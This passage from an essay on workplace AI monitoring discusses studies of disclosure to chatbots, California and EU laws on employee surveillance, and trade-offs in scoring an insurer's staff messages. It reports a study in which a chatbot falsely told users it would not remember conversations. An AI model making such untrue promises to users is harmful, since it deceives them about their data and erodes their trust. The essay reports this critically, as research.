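The study doesn't show whether privacy controls make people more honest. Li and colleagues counted identifying details and rated the answers, but they had no record of what participants had really done in their job interviews. The subject was only moderately sensitive, and no participant was talking to an employer. The people who had revealed the most identifying details also removed a smaller share of them with AI-aided editing. The quarter with the most started with an average of 13.3 and removed 36%, while the quarter with the fewest started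 with 3.5 and removed 62%.

A chatbot can also tell people that it will forget what they say. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, had 127 people talk to a chatbot on two days, once about hobbies and once about loneliness and relationships. The chatbot called itself a friendly stranger that would not remember the conversation for about half of them, and a companion that would for the rest.

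Forgetting did not significantly change how honest people said they had been. On a scale from 1 to 7, their ratings averaged 6.58 with the stranger and 6.45 with the companion. Both averages were already close to the maximum, and people who lied to the chatbot may also have lied in their ratings. Forgetting did make people more comfortable when the chatbot asked about loneliness on the first day (5.9 against 5.2). One participant who talked to the companion about relationships wrote, "I kept some responses vague". When the chatbot began with hobbies, however, the difference in comfort was no longer significant, and people enjoyed the companion more when it later asked about loneliness. Making a chatbot forget may therefore make it less appealing to users.

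The stranger's promise was also untrue. Cox and colleagues recorded what everyone wrote, to count words and fix technical problems, although they did not read the contents. The participants had no way of knowing this. An employee can't check whether her company deletes her messages as promised either, so an outside auditor may need to verify it. A false promise can produce franker messages for a while, but after the first leak people would not believe the next promise.

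### Which separations the law requires

On 30 September 2026, California approved several laws about AI at work, but none generally stops an employer from training AI on monitoring data. From July 2027, SB 947 will require a human reviewer when employers rely on AI to discipline or dismiss staff. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employee can also ask for a description of her own data if the employer relied mainly on an automated system for such a decision. The employer may not retaliate against employees for using their rights under the law.

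These rules would do little for the handler. A friendly meeting about the garage is probably not a disciplinary decision, so most of her rights would not apply. If the company did discipline her, the reviewer could corroborate the score with the same messages that produced it. The retaliation rule could protect her if she complained that the company had broken this law, but a suspicion about a garage is not such a complaint.

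AB 1883 bans workplace surveillance tools that use AI to infer employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems (GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026)). The insurer could still score messages for signs of fraud but not of anger or anxiety. Earlier drafts would also have regulated employers' use of worker data more generally, but legislators removed that part (version history in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026)). AB 1331 restricts surveillance tools only in workplace bathrooms (GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026)).

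Another Californian rule conflicts with keeping data only briefly. Since October 2025, civil rights regulations have required employers to keep the inputs and outputs of automated decision systems about an employee or applicant for four years, along with data used to customise a system for that employer (The Recorder's *California 2026 Employment Law Update* (2025)). These records can help someone prove discrimination. An employer can reconcile the two aims by denying managers and model developers access to the records, but an employee may find this less reassuring than deletion.

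In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, Merchant (2026) reports that Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center welcomed the new laws but called employers' use of electronic monitoring "the wild west". According to Lansing, a coalition of labour and research groups wants workers to be able to see and correct their data. At the insurer, this could improve the labels, because a handler could explain why a message that scored 91 was harmless. But it would also help handlers work out which words to avoid.

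European Union law comes closer to requiring separation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes, not to use them in ways incompatible with those purposes, and not to keep them in identifiable form for longer than needed. An insurer that had collected messages only to detect fraud would have to justify using them to train a new model. But the GDPR allows some reuse, depending on the case, and a company can name both purposes from the start if it has a legal basis for each.

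Two other EU rules are narrower. The AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A 2024 directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, stops digital labour platforms from processing workers' private conversations. The directive covers people such as delivery riders who find work through an app, so it would not protect an insurance company's staff.

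### When less monitoring lets harm pass

Employers can object that these measures help wrongdoers avoid detection. A dishonest handler may be in one of the unmonitored teams, and with a short retention period, evidence may be deleted before anyone looks for it. California employers made a similar objection to AB 1883. California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) described the bill as severely restraining safety and management tools, such as those that track productivity or access to worksites. The final text, however, bans only inferring emotions and collecting neural data, and it allows other surveillance, including for safety.

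The objection is stronger against measures that would stop the insurer from reading messages. In the earlier example with 40 serious incidents a year, monitoring reduced staff reports of them from 20 to 8. The system's message scores therefore have to reveal at least 12 unreported incidents to make up for the lost reports. If they reveal 15, the company knows about 23 incidents in total, but if they reveal only 5, it knows about 13 and would have learned more by not reading the messages. Even when the scores reveal enough incidents, they may be of a different kind from those that staff stopped reporting.

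The insurer can keep checking payments but stop scoring what handlers write to one another. Where a missed warning could lead to a death, it may reasonably decide to read messages even if people become less frank. It can still keep those messages out of the next model's training data, or at least test that model on data from unmonitored teams.

Comparing monitored and unmonitored teams, with audits of both, would also help show whether the scoring finds enough to be worthwhile. The comparison should run long enough for people to learn what triggers an alert, because the system may then find less. It might find 15 unreported incidents in its first year but only 5 in its third.
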